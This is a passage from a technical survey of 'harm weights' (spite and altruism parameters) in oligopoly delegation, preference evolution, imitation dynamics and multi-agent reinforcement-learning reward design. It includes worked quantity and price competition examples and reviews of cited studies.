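A sales bonus makes a manager act as if costs were lower than they are. It differs from a harm weight because the manager doesn't care what the rival earns. In the quantity example above, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give each firm an output of 4.8 and a profit of 11.52, less than the 13.5 it earns with harm weights. A sales bonus raises a manager's output but leaves the manager just as willing to cut it when the rival expands, so each owner has more to gain by pushing output up. By contrast, a manager with a harm weight of s = 1/3 cuts only one unit for every three the rival adds.

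The distortion arises only when there is a small number of rivals. A monopolist has no rival to intimidate, and Fershtman and Judd prove that in quantity competition the incentive approaches pure profit as the number of firms grows.

Vickers had studied delegation slightly earlier, using a contract closer to a harm weight. As Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) describe it in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, the manager maximises the firm's profit minus θ times the industry's average profit. With two firms, that average includes half of the firm's own profit, so the equivalent harm weight is s = θ/(2 − θ).

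*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) uses the harm weight itself, with the opposite sign. In its example, the owners' choice of s depends on how similar the products are. Let z be the number of customers a firm gains when its rival raises its price by one unit, divided by the number it loses when it raises its own price by one unit. In equilibrium, s is z/(2 + z) if the managers set quantities and −z/(2 − z) if they set prices. When managers set quantities, s approaches 1/3 as the products become identical. The price example above has z = 1/2, which gives s = −1/3.

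Their main result is that price and quantity competition end at the same prices. If the firms in the price example chose quantities instead, self-interested managers would produce amounts that sold at 4.8. The owners would choose s = 0.2, and the price would fall to 4.5, the same price that price-setting managers reach after their owners make them kinder. Owners who can freely adjust s make quantity competition harsher and price competition gentler until the prices are the same. This result can fail if the weights are restricted. Fershtman and Judd suggest that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal because it would so clearly help firms collude. If only s ≥ 0 were allowed, the price-setting owners in the example would stay at s = 0 and earn 32.

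### Doing better than whom?

Koçkesen and colleagues ask when a player who cares about relative standing will earn more base payoff than a self-interested opponent in a symmetric game. The first player values both its own payoff and the ratio of that payoff to the group average, which is close to having a positive s. In two-player games with strategic complements, this player always earns more than the opponent unless both choose the same action.

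To prove this, suppose the self-interested player earned more than the other player in the pricing game and the two charged different prices. The self-interested player's price is its best reply to the other player's price. With strategic complements, that price must also be a better reply to itself than the other player's price is. The other player could therefore increase its profit and earn as much as the self-interested player by charging the same price, so the original prices were not an equilibrium.

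When actions are strategic substitutes, the result requires further conditions, including that the base game has no asymmetric equilibria. Chicken does have them, and in one version of it, Koçkesen and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the player who cares about relative standing swerves and earns less than its opponent.

In these theorems, advantage is always relative to the opponent, so the harmful price-setter above has an advantage even though its harm term reduces its own profit.

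A designer needs to know whether a player gains from a distorted objective when its opponent maximises its own payoff. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that, in almost every game with continuous actions and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of distortion is better for the player than none.

The reason is that a small distortion barely lowers the agent's profit if the rival doesn't react. In the quantity game, a weight of s = 0.1 moves the agent's output from 4 to about 4.26. With no reaction from the rival, this would lower the agent's profit by only 0.07, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. But the rival does react, by cutting its output to 3.87, which adds 0.55 to the agent's profit. The theorem doesn't determine whether spite or altruism helps. If a little spite lowers the agent's profit, as in the pricing game, a little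 altruism raises it.

### If the rival can't see the weight

All of these results assume that the rival knows or learns about the distortion. If it doesn't, the harm term lowers the agent's own profit in the quantity game. A rival that expects a self-interested opponent produces 4, so an agent with s = 1 earns 12 and the rival earns 8.

A reputation for spite doesn't solve the problem if the rival can't check whether it is accurate. If rivals expect s = 1 and produce 3 units, a designer who secretly removes the harm term will produce 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. Every designer has the same incentive, so rivals should stop believing in the harm term, and each side returns to producing 4 units.

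In between, the incentive grows with the chance of being found out. Suppose a self-interested rival discovers the weight with probability p, and otherwise relies on a correct expectation of what designers usually choose. Each extra unit from the agent now makes the rival withdraw half a unit with probability p, so the designer's best output satisfies

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ + (p/2) · q₁ = 0

In equilibrium q₂ = 6 − q₁/2, which gives q₁ = 12/(3 − p) and s = p/(2 − p). If the rival finds out half the time (p = 1/2), the designer picks a weight of s = 1/3 and earns 17.28. If it finds out one time in ten (p = 1/10), the designer picks a weight of about 0.05 and earns 16.27.

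Work on how preferences evolve supports this conclusion. In these models, people act on their preferences but reproduce, or attract imitators, according to their base payoffs. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible preference and varies how often people can observe each other's. If nobody can observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which in the quantity game means 4 units each. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) reaches the same conclusion for games between separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. It also reports that Ok and Vega-Redondo found in 2001 that self-interest is stable in a very wide range of environments when people cannot observe preferences and interact in relatively small groups.

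Making preferences fully observable doesn't make mutual spite stable either. Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be efficient in that case. Two agents with s = 1/3 earn 13.5 each but could earn 18 each by each producing 3, so that pair would not last if every alternative preference were available.

The quality of the information may matter more than how often it arrives. Dekel and colleagues show that even a rare signal can upset an equilibrium if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that a nearly uninformative signal can't upset an equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by deviating, however often the signal arrives. But moderate noise doesn't always restore self-interest. Heifetz and colleagues give an example where players observe each other's preferences imperfectly and the population still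 doesn't settle on maximising base payoffs.

### Does a frozen policy count as a commitment?

Developers often train an agent and then freeze its policy before using it. Freezing the policy provides the commitment, because an agent that produces 6 will go on producing 6 until someone retrains it. A manager's contract is a weaker commitment, since the owner can quietly renegotiate it.

The rival can observe the agent's output and adjust to it without knowing that the agent was trained with a harm term. If the agent produces 6 units in every round, a self-interested rival that learns by trial and error will find that it earns the most by producing 3. Fershtman and Judd similarly suggest that managers would eventually learn each other's incentives through repeated play.

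While its rival is still learning, the harmful agent earns 4 less per round than a self-interested agent would. Once the rival has cut its output from 4 to 3, the harmful agent earns 2 more per round. If the rival takes 1,000 rounds to make that cut, the harmful agent needs another 2,000 to make up the lost profit. If the rival's policy is frozen too, and its designer trained it against self-interested opponents, it never makes the cut. The same may happen in an anonymous market, where a rival that meets many different agents adapts to the average one and cannot recognise the one that produces 6.

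The result also depends on what each designer fixes. If both simultaneously fix a constant output, they play the original quantity game, and each produces 4 in equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd make this point about contracts that order a manager to produce a set amount. The rival's owner can't manipulate such a manager and so has no reason to distort incentives. The equilibrium at s = 1/3 arises only if the agents still respond to each other after the designers have chosen their weights. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a related objection to the evolutionary models, which assume that players always choose a best response given their preferences and beliefs. Once the model allows players who commit to an action regardless of their opponent, preferences about other people's payoffs are no longer the only stable solution.

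Learning algorithms can respond to a commitment without observing it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast their pricing algorithm learns. The algorithms gradually shift from a high price to a low one, and each reacts only to the other's current pricing. If undercutting is more tempting against a high-priced rival, a faster algorithm slows the rival's price cuts, and learning faster always raises the firm's profit. If undercutting is more tempting against a low-priced rival, a faster algorithm makes the rival cut prices faster. In one numerical example of this second case, a firm whose rival learns at a rate of 1 does best with a rate of about 0.91. The commitment here is a learning rate instead of a harm weight, but its value depends on the same distinction between substitutes and complements.

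Human rivals are less predictable. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, ran a pricing experiment with 300 participants, two thirds of whom could use a frozen algorithm that had learned to collude. The algorithm charged 4, the most that customers would pay, as long as both firms had done so in the previous round. If a rival undercut it, it charged 1, and it returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. A rival that undercut it with a price of 3 earned 180 in that round and at most 30 in the next, less than the 240 it would have earned over two rounds by staying at 4. Participants still undercut the algorithm, and by the last of the five games, prices were lower in both groups with access to it than in the group without it.

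The algorithm in that experiment had no harm term, so we can't infer from the result how people would treat a spiteful agent. But it shows that people may not choose their most profitable reply to a frozen policy. The harmful agent's profit of 18 in the quantity game depends on the rival accepting 9. If the rival keeps its output at 4 out of stubbornness or anger, it earns 8, only 1 less than if it cut its output, and the harmful agent earns 12.

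## Which harm weights survive imitation and selection?

Agents that copy whichever of them earned more can become aggressive even if no one gives them a harm term. In the earlier example, the two quantity-setting firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If firm 1 raises its output to 6, its profit falls to 12, but firm 2's falls further, to 8. If firm 2 then copies firm 1 because it earned more, both produce 6 and earn nothing.

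Copying won't bring them back. Suppose firm 2 cuts its output from 6 to 3. Its profit rises from 0 to 9, but firm 1's rises from 0 to 18, so firm 2 now looks like the firm with the worse strategy. The gap between their profits is

r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂)

As long as the margin is positive, the firm that produces more always earns more.

The same thing happens to the two firms that set prices. If both charge 4 and one cuts its price to 3, its profit falls from 32 to 30, but its rival's falls to 28. Copying therefore leads both firms to charge 3, as two relative-payoff agents would.

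Economists often assumed that firms maximise profit, on the grounds that firms that didn't would not survive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this argument fails when firms have market power. A firm that gives up profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers its competitors' chances more, it becomes more likely to outlast them.

### Stability in a finite population

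Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot spread once everyone else uses it. The usual definition assumes an infinite population, in which one mutant has no noticeable effect on the others' average payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea to populations where it does. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, give the condition for N players who all compete at once. Strategy x is stable if, for every alternative y,

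payoff to x against one y and N − 2 x's ≥ payoff to y against N − 1 x's

This inequality compares the mutant's payoff with the others' payoffs after the mutant has arrived, whereas the condition for a Nash equilibrium compares it with what the mutant would have earned by not deviating. A stable strategy therefore maximises the gap between a player's own payoff and its opponents', which makes it a Nash equilibrium between agents with s = 1.

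When agents instead meet in pairs and each plays every other agent once, an incumbent meets the mutant in only one of its N − 1 matches. Any harm the mutant does in that match lowers the incumbent's average payoff by only 1/(N − 1) of the harm. The population therefore behaves as if s = 1/(N − 1).

In the stag hunt, for example, a single hare hunter in a population of four averages 3. The other three average 2.67, since each gets 0 from one match and 4 from the other two, so they have reason to copy the hare hunter. In a population of six, the stag hunters average 3.2, so the hare hunter has reason to copy them. The averages are equal in a population of five, where 1/(N − 1) is 1/4, the harm weight at which stag hunting stops being an equilibrium.

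A large total population doesn't guarantee a small weight. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, describes a result that Hilbe proved in 2011 for an infinite population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of size N. Let G be the table of payoffs to each strategy against each other strategy, and let its transpose Gᵀ list the opponent's payoffs. Selection then acts as if the payoffs were

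(1 − 1/N) · G − (1/N) · Gᵀ

Dividing by 1 − 1/N gives a harm weight of 1/(N − 1) again. The weight depends on how many others each agent competes with for survival.

*Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) finds the same effect of size in ultimatum bargaining, where a larger population weakens the evolution of spite. But Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) found an exception in *Prejudice driven spite*. Some of their players are prejudiced, so they make better offers to players like themselves and worse offers to everyone else. Spiteful players offer little and demand a lot. When the prejudice passes a threshold, the share of spiteful players jumps and spite becomes the dominant behaviour, and this jump is sharper in larger populations.

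### Imitation and the competitive price

In 1997 Vega-Redondo proved that imitation leads to the competitive price when firms compete by choosing quantities. In the model, any number of identical firms choose from a finite list of quantities. Each period, a firm copies a quantity that earned the highest profit in the previous period or, occasionally, tries a random one. As these experiments become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome, in which each firm produces as though it had no influence on the price.

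The proof is short for a market with a margin of 12 minus total output. With n firms, the competitive quantity is 12/n each, which leaves no margin. If k firms produce that amount and the rest produce q, the margin is (n − k)(12/n − q), and each competitive firm out-earns each of the others by

(n − k)(12/n − q)²

This is positive for any other q. If all firms produce the same amount and one tries the competitive quantity, that choice will therefore spread. Once all firms produce the competitive quantity, a change by a single firm will die out.

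Alós-Ferrer and Ania proved that imitation has this effect in any symmetric game with a strategy that earns more than any alternative, however many players use that alternative. In one of their examples, players compete for a prize, and spending more raises a player's chance of winning. With two players, a prize of 100 and chances proportional to spending raised to the power 0.8, self-interested players spend 20 each and gain 30 on average. Imitators end up spending 40 each and gain 10 on average.

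The theorem depends on the firms being identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that if costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which firms choose the same quantity recurs some of the time. But when they ran the market with human participants, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

The intense competition that imitation produces may not last. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, participants played for 1,200 periods without knowing how profits were calculated, but they could see every firm's output and profit. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 periods, and an experiment that stopped there would have supported the theory that imitation leads to intense competition. But output began to fall after 100 periods, and the firms eventually colluded.

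Firms may also stop imitating. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms switch between copying the top earner and choosing the best reply to the previous period's outputs, according to each rule's average past profit. Imitators earn more while the two rules coexist, as in the duopoly, where an imitator producing 6 earns 18 and a best-replier earns 9. But if the imitator has earned nothing for a long time before its rival switches, its average stays below 9 for a while, and it may switch too, even though it now earns more than its rival each round. Ding and colleagues prove that the long-run outcomes include one in which every firm chooses best replies and produces the ordinary equilibrium quantity.

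### Selection by the result of each contest

A large population gives no protection against spite if agents copy whoever beat them in the last contest. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modelled this with a version of the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of different strategies change in an infinite population. Agents meet in random pairs, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. If the comparison uses each strategy's average payoff across the population, the share xᵢ of strategy i changes at the rate

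xᵢ · (average payoff of i − average payoff of everyone)

This is the standard equation, and it leaves no room for spite. If the comparison instead uses what the two agents have just earned from each other, the same equation applies with G replaced by G − Gᵀ. A mixture that gives the contest result a weight of s and the population average a weight of 1 − s produces

G − s · Gᵀ

which is the payoff table for agents with harm weight s. None of these agents needs to care about its opponent's payoff.

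Morgan and Steiglitz tested the equation on Hawk–Dove, a version of the game of chicken. Two doves share a resource worth 0.4. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight at a joint cost of 0.6, which leaves each with −0.1. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the number of hawks settled at 667 with s = 0, at 815 with s = 0.1, and at 1,000 with s = 0.2 or 0.4. The average payoff is about 0.067 with 667 hawks, almost zero with 815, and −0.1 with 1,000. Morgan and Steiglitz expect s to be small in nature, because animals' survival rarely depends on a single opponent. In a knockout tournament, survival does depend on one opponent at a time, so when two hawks meet, one of them always advances, however badly both did.

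Harm weights can evolve, just as actions can. If base payoffs decide which agents reproduce and opponents can see each other's weights, the weights that profit-seeking designers would choose are stable. These are 1/3 in the quantity example and −1/3 in the price example. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters in games with quadratic payoffs like these. More generally, *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that altruism is stable in simple models where agents' actions help each other, as a higher price helps a rival, and that spite is stable where their actions harm each other, as a higher output does. If agents can't see the weights, Possajennikov proves that only self-interest is stable.

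Ranking the two firms in each market against each other favours s = 1 in both examples. An agent with that weight always produces 6 or charges 3, depending on the example, and no opponent can out-earn it. A larger weight does worse. For example, against an opponent producing 6, an agent with s = 3 would produce 12 and push the price 6 below cost. It would lose 72, while its opponent would lose 36.

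These results are based on base payoffs. Karev instead lets populations with different weights compete on their effective rewards, and finds that selection favours s = 0 (self-interest) in one prisoner's dilemma and s = 1 in another. The difference comes from the sign of the payoff for mutual defection. In the first game, mutual defection pays each player 1, so the effective reward is 1 − s, which is highest at s = 0. In the second, it pays −2, so the effective reward is −2(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1. Adding 3 to every payoff in the second game would reverse the result without changing anyone's best action. A designer who evolves harm weights should therefore never rank agents by rewards that include the weights.

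### Choosing partners

Partner choice can spread spite or remove it, depending on whether agents can refuse a partner. For example, a normal meeting might give each agent a payoff of 1, while a spiteful agent gives up 0.2 of its own payoff to lower its partner's by 0.8. Each round, every agent chooses another to visit, and nobody can turn a visitor away. Agents learn whom to visit by reinforcement, returning more often to hosts that gave them high payoffs. They occasionally compare payoffs with an agent they often meet, and copy its behaviour if its payoff per meeting was higher.

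Everyone learns to visit the agents that do no harm. A lone spiteful agent therefore receives no visitors, and it averages 0.8 per meeting from visiting a harmless host. The host gets 0.2 from that meeting and 1 from each of two others on average, or about 0.73 per meeting. The host may therefore copy the spiteful agent, but not the reverse. In a simplified version of the model, spite is expected to spread whenever the harm is more than three times its cost. If everyone adopts it, each agent earns 0 instead of 1.

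Every million-round simulation of the full model with 50 agents ended with nearly all agents spiteful or nearly all harmless. Spite reliably took over once the harm was large enough compared with what the spiteful agent lost by inflicting it, even if only one agent was spiteful at the start. It died out when agents compared total payoffs instead of payoffs per meeting, because spiteful agents receive few visits. It also failed to take over when agents were very slow to forget past payoffs, since they kept visiting hosts that had turned spiteful.

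In these simulations, agents used reinforcement learning only to choose partners, and spite spread by imitation. An agent that also learned its behaviour from its own payoffs would have little reason to become spiteful, because causing harm always lowers its payoff by 0.2.

In Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), two agents can leave their current partners for each other only if both would be better off by their own preferences, but evolution selects on base payoffs. Wang and Wu prove that a type of agent loses out if two of its members, choosing their favourite among the arrangements that neither would break, earn less base payoff than they could together. This rules out a harm weight above 1/4 in the stag hunt, because two such agents can only hunt hares together and earn 2 each, while a competing type that hunts stags with its own kind earns 4 each.

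Self-interest fails the same test in the prisoner's dilemma, where self-interested agents defect against each other. One type never does worse than its competitors, even when agents can't see each other's types. It values only partnerships with its own kind, and within them it maximises the pair's joint payoff. Spiteful agents can't exploit it because it places no value on pairing with them.

### Populations of learning agents

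Population-based training combines learning with selection by training many agents at once and periodically replacing the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its use with groups of language-model agents. In the version that *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes, an agent that loses too often to another copies the winner's policy, settings (such as the learning rate) and reward parameters, then makes small random changes to some of them. The loser also copies the winner's harm weight if it is one of the reward parameters.

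The rule for deciding which agents to copy determines which weight has the advantage.

| Basis for choosing which agents to copy | Harm weight favoured |
|---|---|
| Who earned more in the same match, or a rating based on such wins | 1 |
| Who earned the most in a market where all of them compete | 1, on the rivals' average |
| Average payoff over pairwise matches in a population of N | 1/(N − 1) |
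| Payoff against frozen opponents from outside the population | 0 |
| Joint payoff of two agents that share one reward function | −1 |

A league of 30 agents that ranks them by average payoff favours a harm weight of only about 0.03. If the league instead awards each match to the agent that earns more, the favoured weight is 1 regardless of the number of agents, because winning 2 to 1 counts as much as winning 10 to 9. Elo and other ratings calculated from wins and losses have the same effect. In a constant-sum game such as Go, the choice of ranking method makes no difference.

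Selection can also work against harm. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) evolved small networks that shape agents' rewards, and scored them by apples collected minus penalties for tagging. In one version, each of five players had its own reward network. In another, all five shared one, so a network that encouraged its players to harm each other would lower its own score. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) trained agents separately on different reward signals and removed the signals that scored worst on a chosen goal. Selecting for the largest winning margin therefore favours s = 1, while selecting for the most points favours s = 0.

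The weights in the table follow from mathematical arguments about agents that keep one strategy until they copy another. Trained agents also learn between copies. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), each agent treats the others as part of its environment and learns to maximise its own expected return over many games. For the two quantity-setting firms, that kind of learning moves output towards 4 each, while copying the higher earner moves it towards 6. The theorems don't determine where firms that do both would settle, and the measurements above come from human participants and simulated agents with a few simple rules. A direct test would train the same population twice in a mixed-motive game, copying the winners of matches in one run and the highest scorers against frozen outside opponents in the other. If the theory carries over to trained agents, the run that copies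 match winners should end with lower base payoffs.

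## How is the harm weight built into a learning agent's reward?

The harm weight s can affect a learning agent only through its reward. How the designer computes that reward depends on how much of the rivals' payoffs the program can observe and whether the weight stays fixed during training. Researchers built most existing methods to make agents kinder, so a designer who wants spite has to change a sign or remove a limit. With some methods, this has unexpected effects.

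### A fixed weight

The simplest method subtracts the rivals' average payoff, multiplied by the harm weight s, from the agent's own payoff at every step. This requires observing every rival's payoff, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

It helps to compute the effective reward separately from the base payoffs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) does this for 20 simulated environments in which agents partly cooperate and partly compete. The user can switch between three reward settings while each environment's payoffs stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the reward. The toolkit in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) has a competitive setting that subtracts whatever one agent receives from the others' total. If the others share that loss equally, every agent has s = 1.

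Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, use a competition parameter α, which can be anything from 0 up to but not including 1:

U₁ = (1 − α) · r₁ − α · (average base payoff of the others)

As in the dollar-auction model, s = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 means s = 1 and α = 0.8 means s = 4. The paper describes agents with α above 0.5 as caring more about their own rewards than about their competitors', but the formula implies the opposite. The experiments, on underwater pursuit and competing sellers, compare learning algorithms rather than values of α, so they don't measure the effect of the harm weight.

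Some rewards include a competitive term but not a rival's payoff. The racing drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) earn most of their reward for progress around the course (coefficient 1.0) and a little for their ranking. A drone can improve its ranking by flying faster or by slowing an opponent down, so the ranking term could encourage harm. No single value of s describes this term, because overtaking an opponent earns the same reward whether the opponent loses a tenth of a second or ten seconds. A separate penalty for flying close to opponents, which also sets the penalty for collisions, discourages the most direct kind of harm.

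A reward term can also sound more harmful than it is. *Incorporating Rivalry in Reinforcement Learning for a Competitive Game* (Barros, Yalçın and colleagues, 2022) adds a "rivalry" score to the rewards of card-playing agents. Only one part of the score, relative performance, resembles a harm term. The other parts are the agent's confidence in its own moves and a comparison of the players' personality traits.

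### A target angle

McKee and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, penalise an agent for missing a target angle. They calculate the angle and the effective reward as follows:

θ = atan(average base payoff of the others / own base payoff)

U₁ = r₁ − w · |target − θ|

If everyone earns 10, the angle is 45°. If the agent earns 10 while the others lose 10 on average, it is −45°. Spiteful target angles are therefore negative. The last column of the table gives the harm weight for a simpler version of the method, described below, that uses the angle to set two fixed weights.

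| Target angle | Division of payoffs at that angle | s in the simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | The agent gains and the others get nothing | 0 |
| −27° | The agent gains 2 for every 1 the others lose | 0.5 |
| −45° | The agent gains 1 for every 1 the others lose | 1 |
| −63° | The agent gains 1 for every 2 the others lose | 2 |
| −90° | The agent gets nothing and the others lose | Pure suppressor |

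McKee and colleagues trained agents only with targets from 0° to 90°. Their formula would cause several problems with negative targets. One is that an ordinary arctangent depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. That ratio is −1 whether the agent gains 10 and the others lose 10 or the agent loses 10 and the others gain 10, so an agent with a target of −45° would avoid the penalty in both cases. The two-argument arctangent found in most programming languages fixes this by using the signs of both payoffs.

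In a game where nobody can lose points, the angle θ is never below 0°. An agent with a target of −45° is penalized in proportion to θ + 45°, and one with a target of −80° in proportion to θ + 80°. The two penalties differ by a constant, so in episodes of fixed length both agents have the same incentives as an agent with a target of 0°. The designer can make them more hostile only by raising w.

When losses are possible, an agent can overshoot its target angle by doing too much harm. If it earns 10 while the others lose 20, the angle is −63°, and an agent with a target of −45° incurs a penalty. An agent with a linear weight of s = 1 would instead count the additional loss as a gain.

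The penalty weight w also needs tuning for each game. Multiplying every payoff by 10 makes r₁ ten times larger but leaves the angle unchanged, so the penalty matters less. McKee and colleagues tried several values in populations of 20 altruistic agents and kept those that produced the highest total reward: 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other. A designer of spiteful agents would need another criterion, since spite tends to lower total reward.

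The angle also depends on when rewards arrive. Suppose an agent collects an apple now and the others collect one each five steps later. They have all earned the same amount, but the angle is 0° at the first moment and 90° at the second. McKee and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing rewards over time. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem in a reward that favours equality by replacing each step's rewards with discounted sums of future rewards. A linear weight needs neither change, because subtracting payoffs step by step gives the same total as subtracting the sums.

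The simpler version comes from McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. It drops the penalty and weights the agent's own payoff by cos θ and the others' average by sin θ, where the designer chooses θ. This gives s = −tan θ. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses the same formula without smoothing. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies it to costs instead of payoffs, and describes the range from 0° to −90° as running from selfish to purely competitive. Equal changes in θ can change s by very different amounts. For example, moving from −40° to −45° raises s from 0.84 to 1, while moving from −80° to −85° raises it from 5.7 to 11.4.

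Psychologists avoid the problem with positive payoffs by measuring the angle from a different starting point. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes a method in which people choose between divisions of money that lie on a circle of radius 50, centred on the point where each person gets 50. A selfish person takes 100 and gives the other person 50. A competitive person with an angle of −45° takes about 85 and gives about 15. The angle is negative because the other person receives less than 50, even though nobody loses money. A designer could similarly subtract a baseline, such as what self-interested agents earn, before computing the angle in the penalty method. Keeping a rival below that baseline would then count as harm.

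### Random weights in each episode

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) trains agents under many weights. At the start of each episode, the program divides the agents into random groups. Within each group, it draws numbers between 0 and 1 for how much each agent values its own reward and everyone else's, then scales each agent's numbers to add up to 1. An agent given 0.9 for itself and 0.6 for its only partner ends up with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, or s = −0.67.

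Each agent sees a noisy copy of these weights and is told how noisy that copy is. An agent that can't tell whether another is a friend has to judge by the other's behaviour. Baker then tests the agents in the original game, where each agent is selfish and is told so.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained on random weights learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never emerged when group members shared rewards almost equally and knew their weights exactly.

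Training agents with weights that made them value each other's rewards also produced agents that could harm a rival for profit. In a survival game with enough food for two of the three agents, where each maximised only its own reward, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker interprets this as two agents forming a coalition and keeping the third away from the food.

All the reported experiments used weights of zero or more. Baker mentions that later trials with antisocial preferences "produced emergence of reputation much more stably", but gives no data. We therefore don't know whether random harm weights would make agents more profitable, or just better at recognising enemies.

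Negative weights would also need to be scaled differently. Suppose an agent draws weights of 0.4 for itself and −0.6 for its rival, which should mean s = 1.5. Dividing them by their sum, −0.2, gives −2 and 3, which would reward the agent for its own losses and its rival's gains. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 here, keeps the intended weights.

The method needs every agent's payoffs during training but not afterwards. Training can be slow, as in the survival game, which took millions of episodes. A single trained network can act on any harm weight in the range it trained on, so a researcher could compare several values of s without retraining. But because the network learned to play against opponents with random harm weights, it may behave differently from an agent trained in a population where everyone has the same s.

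### Weights that respond to results

The weight can also change as the agent learns how well it is doing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SA-IGA*, give each agent a social attitude w between 0 and 1. The agent adjusts its strategy in small steps to increase

V₁ = (1 − w) · own expected payoff + w · average expected payoff of all agents

The agent also adjusts w by adding a small multiple of the difference between its own expected payoff and the average, so it becomes more social when it earns more than the average and more selfish when it earns less. With two agents, the agent's own payoff makes up half the weight in the average, so s = −w/(2 − w). The agent can therefore move from pure self-interest at w = 0 to valuing both payoffs equally at w = 1, but it can't become spiteful.

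Zhang and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is stable if both agents have w below 0.4 (s above −0.25), and mutual cooperation is stable if both have w above 0.8 (s below −0.67). Pairs that started with w = 0.85 learned to cooperate from each of 20 random starting strategies.

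However, the agents don't always become kinder. Two defectors earn the same amount, so neither is above or below the average, and their values of w stop changing. A pair that starts with low values can therefore stay in mutual defection. When a cooperative agent faces a selfish opponent that keeps defecting, it falls below the average and lowers w, which protects it from exploitation.

If w could fall below 0, the same rule would produce spite. A value of −1 gives s = 1/3 and a value of −2 gives s = 1/2, although s never quite reaches 1. An agent would become more spiteful while it was behind and less spiteful once it was ahead, rather like an inequity-averse player whose weight also depended on how long it had been losing. But if two such agents reduced each other's payoffs to zero, their payoffs would be equal and their weights would stop changing, so nothing in the rule would stop them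 from harming each other.

The original algorithm requires each agent to know the payoff table and its opponent's strategy. Zhang and colleagues also provide a practical version, SA-PGA. After each round, an SA-PGA agent observes only its own reward and the average reward, and it estimates the rest. In both versions the designer fixes the rule for changing the weight, whereas one of the simulated market makers trained by Wang, Ventre and Polukarov could choose its own weight.

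### Changing the weight on a schedule

A schedule changes the weight according to how much the agent has trained, regardless of the results. For example, s might rise steadily from 0 to its final value over the first million steps and then stay there. Research on schedules for harm weights seems scarce. The closest precedent comes from work on cooperation, where Baker suggests slowly increasing how much agents share rewards, as Berner and colleagues did when training agents to play the video game Dota 2.

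One reason to start the harm weight at zero is that untrained agents act almost at random. Early in training, the self-interested agents that McKee and colleagues studied fired their punishment beams so often that their returns were negative, and they soon learned to stop. A harm weight above 0.08, the threshold calculated earlier, would have rewarded those shots. The agents might then have become good at shooting before they learned to harvest apples.

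The timing of changes to the harm weight can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the earlier stag hunt, two agents that began by hunting stags 80% of the time drifted towards hares at s = 0.2. If the weight instead starts at 0 and rises to 0.2, they hunt stags more often at first. To keep hunting stags at s = 0.2, they need to be doing so more than 92% of the time. If they pass that level before the weight reaches 0.2, they continue to hunt stags and earn 4 each instead of 2.

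Removing a harm weight may not undo its effects. If the designer sets s to 0 after the same agents have trained at s = 0.3 until both hunt hares, hunting hares is still each agent's best reply to the other.

Agents may also fail to respond when the harm weight increases late in training. They usually explore less as training continues, so an agent that has stopped firing its beam may never discover that firing has become worthwhile. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the harm weight has no effect.

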